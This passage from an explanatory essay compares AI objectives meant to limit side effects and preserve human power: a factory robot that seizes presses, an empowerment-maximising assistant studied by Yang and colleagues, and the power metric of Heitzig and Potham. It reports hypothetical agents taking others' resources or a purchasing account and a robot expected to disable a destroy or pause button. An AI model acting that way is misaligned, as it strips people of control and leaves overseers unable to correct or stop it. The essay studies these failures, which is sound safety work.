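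In the factory with the fast robot, taking the presses gives the robot 18 extra bolts and leaves the staff with 6 fewer widgets. The robot still takes the presses when both coefficients are 1, and it leaves them alone only if α₂ is more than three times α₁. To choose this ratio, the designer has to decide how many bolts a widget is worth. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may have very different scales, and they leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions.

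The takeover would be bad under most hypotheses about the staff's prospects, since the staff can make less of almost anything with two presses than with eight. If the robot got ten new presses from elsewhere, that would not be bad under these hypotheses, unless the designer had included goals about who is in control. So this agent would have little reason to ask in either case.

### Whose ability counts

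Other researchers reward an agent for a person's empowerment, meaning that person's influence over what happens. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that maximizes one user's empowerment while a bystander shares the same gridworld. The user and bystander each head for a goal square and get a new random one when they reach it. Both follow fixed policies, so the bystander never learns to respond to the assistant.

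The assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant and under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated gridworlds, depending on the conditions. Changing the assistant's objective made a large difference even in identical layouts. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

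They argue that empowerment can reveal a loss that AUP and reachability measures miss. If an assistant carried a bystander through every room in turn, regardless of what she did, all the rooms would remain accessible, but she would have no influence over where she went. However, an assistant that maximizes empowerment considers no hypotheses about what anyone wants. In these experiments, two people's abilities conflict, and the objective gives the assistant no reason to ask the bystander about the assistant's own power.

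Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham wrote both *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The second paper criticizes AUP for measuring loss from the agent's perspective. Their robot has no reward of its own and forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. To measure a person's power, it estimates her chance of achieving each goal she might have, squares these chances, adds the squares and takes the logarithm of the sum. A person who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has one bit of power, and a person who can choose among four has two bits.

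In the 2025 version, the robot models people as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning. It assumes they plan for the worst it might do unless it has committed otherwise, which gives it a reason to make commitments. The 2026 version accepts any model of how people behave given their goals. Both versions give extra weight to people with little power. With the standard setting in the 2025 paper, the robot can't justify taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving more power to someone who already has such a choice.

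The 2025 paper tested the idea in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and didn't know which one she wanted. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. The test involved only one person and no conflict over resources, so it doesn't show how the robot would handle a case like the factory's. The 2026 paper contains mathematical analysis but no experiments.

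This robot does have a reason to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of getting what she wants by 0.99. If the robot obeys the first order, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly. But the robot asks because she might have misspoken or might later want to undo a choice that can't be undone, not because it doubts whether she wants it to have more power.

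The robot might also resist being shut down permanently. Heitzig and Potham expect it to leave a pause button working in many cases but usually to disable a destroy button, because losing the robot permanently would reduce what people can do. It might disable the pause button too if people depended heavily on the robot. AUP penalizes gains in ability partly to prevent such resistance. The robot could also do research whose results only it could understand, and so become more powerful than the people it was helping. The 2026 paper calls it debatable whether this would be a problem if people also became more powerful.

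Here too, a person's other possible goals can outweigh her objection to the robot's power. Suppose she has ten possible goals and a 50% chance of achieving each. One of them is to keep control of her purchasing account. If the robot takes over the account, she can no longer achieve that goal, but her chance of achieving each of the other nine rises to 90%. Her measured power rises from 1.3 to 2.9 bits, so the robot takes the account even if keeping control of it is her actual goal.

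The 2026 paper suggests a compromise in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals, updates its beliefs about them and weights each goal by its probability. Evidence that the owner wants to keep control would then count against taking the account, and the robot could have a reason to ask her first.
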